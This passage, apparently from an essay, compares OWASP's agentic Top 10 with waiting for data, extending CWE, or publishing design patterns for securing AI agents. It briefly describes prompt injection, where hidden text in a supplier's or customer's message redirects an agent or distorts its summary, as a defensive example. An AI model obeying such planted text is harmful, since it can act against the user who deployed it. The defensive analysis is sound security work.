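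The lists also give small teams an easy place to start. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security told CyberScoop that anyone can list every possible flaw, but that such catalogues confuse people, which he calls "the fog of more". Getting people to agree on ten flaws takes discipline. A two-person company can't repeat that work, and it may well have an agent running before it has a security specialist.

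### Waiting, extending CWE or publishing design patterns

If OWASP had waited for enough incident data to inform its LLM ranking, the list would have come out three years later, in 2026. OWASP's early inclusion of CSRF in its 2007 web list shows that expert judgement can be right even with hardly any data. It won't always be, so OWASP should mark the agentic entries that rest mainly on such judgement.

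Another option is to extend CWE, whose codes already work with scanners and vulnerability databases. In 2017, van der Stock wanted OWASP to work with NIST and MITRE to extend it because some of the most important new weaknesses had no CWE entry. CWE and separate lists can coexist, since MITRE already files SQL injection under the Injection category of the 2017 Web Top 10. But CWE is best at describing mistakes in a product, and excessive agency often comes from how a customer sets the product up.

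Design patterns, or reusable plans for building a system, come closest to the missing remedy. David C points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and to a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that describes architectures for different situations. In one common pattern, the agent fixes its sequence of actions before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks it to summarise a supplier's message and save the summary, hidden text in the message can distort the summary but can't add a step that sends mail. But the agent also can't add a useful step when the message contains something unexpected, so the pattern suits predictable jobs better than open-ended ones.

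The options would give a two-person team building a refund agent quite different things:

| Option | What the team would have now | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Top 10 | Names for the main risks and a first set of safeguards | A detailed design; strong evidence for the order |
| Waiting | Its own judgement and whatever vendors tell it | Common terms |
| Extending CWE | Precise types for coding mistakes | Much help with deciding what the agent should be allowed to do |
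| Design patterns | A plan that limits what an attacker can achieve | Names for incidents; help with risks outside the pattern |

Design patterns would probably help this team the most once it started writing code. But to choose one, the team would first have to know that a customer's message can redirect the agent, which it could learn from the list in a few minutes. OWASP could link each agentic entry to suitable patterns and CWE types. Waratek proposed a similar division in 2017, suggesting that OWASP move the contents of A7 to its separate list of security controls.
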